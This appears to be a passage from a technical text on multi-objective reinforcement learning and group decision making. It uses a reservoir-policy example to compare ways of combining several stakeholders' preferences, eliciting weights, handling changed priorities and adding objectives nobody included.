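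Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If three committee members have weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45, the average is 0.38, which selects D. The third member prefers B and can get it by claiming a weight of 1, which raises the average to 0.57.

A large majority can also override a minority's preference. If nine members have a weight of 0.8 and the tenth has 0.1, the average weight is 0.73 and the group chooses A, although the tenth member values A at only 1.9 and B at 5.3.

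Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that a single utility function for everyone may represent only average preferences. They suggest giving each person a separate utility function over the same objectives, then combining the utilities with a welfare function chosen for fairness. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities and gives the largest weights to the worst off. The Nash function multiplies the utilities. For the ten committee members, the product is about 10% lower for A than for B, so this rule selects B.

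If the welfare function multiplies people's utilities, it doesn't matter whether one person's utility runs to 10 and another's to 100, but it does matter where each scale starts. Someone still has to choose the welfare function, and whether A or B ranks higher can depend on that choice.

They also argue more broadly that the usual advantages of multi-objective reinforcement learning, separate objectives and ready-made policies, could extend to groups whose members hold different values. They describe this use as promising but not established, and they knew of no agent that handled both several values and several people in this way. Most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, typically two to four, whereas one theory of human values lists ten. The stakeholders could also vote on a finished set of policies, though this takes time and has the known weaknesses of voting.

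People may also care about who makes the choice, which Sen gives as one reason the act of choosing matters. Farmers might accept policy B if their delegates helped choose it but reject it if a ministry imposed it, even though its scores for power and irrigation would be the same.

### Opposite answers in defence planning

*A regret-based incremental elicitation for multi-criteria force design* (Mak-Hau, Cao and Yearwood, 2021) proposes a way to question several decision makers about Australia's armed forces. The planners must choose a portfolio from thousands of possible investments, with objectives such as control of land, air and sea. The method extends regret-based questioning, in which each answer narrows the set of possible weights.

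If one person prefers the first of two plans and another prefers the second, the planner keeps both cuts on the weights, leaving only the weights at which the plans tie. Mak-Hau and colleagues see this as an advantage because strong disagreement reduces the possible weights to a single point much sooner.

This goes wrong in the reservoir example because the two ministries disagree about each pair below, and the result depends on which pair the planner happens to ask about.

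| Pair | Energy picks | Agriculture picks | Only weight left | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 2/3 | A or B |
| A and D | A | D | 0.5 | B |
| B and D | B | D | 0.4 | B or D |

After the question about A and D, the planner would report that B has a worst-case regret of zero, although the ministries disagree completely and neither has a weight of 0.5. If it then asked about B and D, no weight would fit all the answers. One dissenter among ten people would have the same effect as an even split.

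Keeping a separate set of weights for each ministry would be better. After the question about A and D, energy's weight is at least 0.5 and agriculture's is at most 0.5. B is still the safest policy, but energy could lose up to 2 points under it and agriculture up to 4. The ministries can negotiate over those figures, whereas a reported regret of zero hides the conflict.

Mak-Hau and colleagues also suggest setting the weights of broad objectives first, then dividing each weight among more detailed objectives. They illustrate the method with a small invented problem and leave its use in defence planning to future work.

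### Modelling types of preference

When many people answer, or one person's priorities vary with the situation, the planner can look for groups of similar answers. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* describes a program that treats each group as a preference type with its own weights. The program estimates the weights and how common each type is. Some questions help it identify the type behind an answer, and others refine the weights within a type.

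One test used 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant, with seven objectives. The simulated answers came from three types of decision maker, who cared mainly about money (40%), the environment (35%) and health (25%). The program found roughly the right shares, though it slightly underestimated the smallest group. Across the tests, its regret was generally lower than that of methods that assume a single utility function. In one comparison, regret fell from 0.697 to 0.282. When the answers all came from one type, a single-utility method did best.

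The program still recommends the design with the highest average utility across the types, and the experiments measured regret against that average. The results therefore show that the program finds this design more efficiently, but not that the health group would accept it. A team could make better use of the types by showing the best design for each one and what the other types would lose by accepting it.

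### When priorities change after the choice

Suppose a drought lowers the authority's weight on power from 0.6 to 0.3. D is now the best policy, and the authority can switch to it without planning again if it kept the coverage set. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that Harland and co-authors built in 2023 to make such switches automatically. It watches the user's reaction to each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and selects another policy.

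An authority should react more slowly than that. At a weight of 0.3, D is worth 1 point more per season than B. If switching loses the equivalent of 3 points through broken contracts, the new priority has to last more than three seasons to justify the switch.

The stored scores may also be out of date. The planner calculated them from the starting conditions, but after five years of B the lake may be lower and farmers may have planted different crops. D might no longer deliver 9 points of irrigation, so the planner should recalculate the scores from the present state before anyone compares them.

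A coverage set also protects only against changes its designers considered. If they assumed linear utility, they discarded C, which the authority may want once it discovers that irrigation needs a minimum amount of water. Storing a policy usually takes little space, so the team should keep the ones it discards, although switching to one later cannot bring back an orchard that has already died.

A review can also mislead because people adapt to what was chosen. After ten years of B, farmers may have planted crops that suit it and factories may depend on its power. Everyone might now prefer B, but they might prefer D if the authority had chosen that. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the original choice was right. A written record of the original reasons and forecasts at least lets reviewers distinguish a change of priorities from a mistaken prediction.

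Smith and colleagues suggest that a system could balance a person's present priorities against their predicted future ones. This would show the trade-offs between the two, but someone would still have to decide how much the future priorities count.

### An objective that nobody included

Changing the weights can't correct for something the planner never measured. Suppose the authority discovers that its policy is killing the river's fish. If the simulator can estimate fish numbers, the planner can run the stored policies again and add a third score to each. That takes little time and may reveal an acceptable replacement.

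The best policy may be missing from the current set, though. As with policy E and flood safety, the planner may have discarded a policy that would be worth keeping under the new objective, or may never have searched for one like it. The planner needs to search again with fish as an objective, and the authority then needs to answer new questions about how much power and irrigation it would give up for fish.

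Vamplew and colleagues say that the objectives must include every aspect that any stakeholder considers relevant. Nobody can guarantee this, but a team that consults only the ministries is likely to hear about power and irrigation and not learn about the effects on fish until the fishing villages complain.

Adding an objective for every possible concern has drawbacks. Smith and colleagues warn that more objectives can make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that a very cautious agent with many objectives might never act. They suggest that this paralysis could sometimes be a good time to ask a person. At each review, the authority can also ask the people affected by the policy about problems that the scores don't measure.
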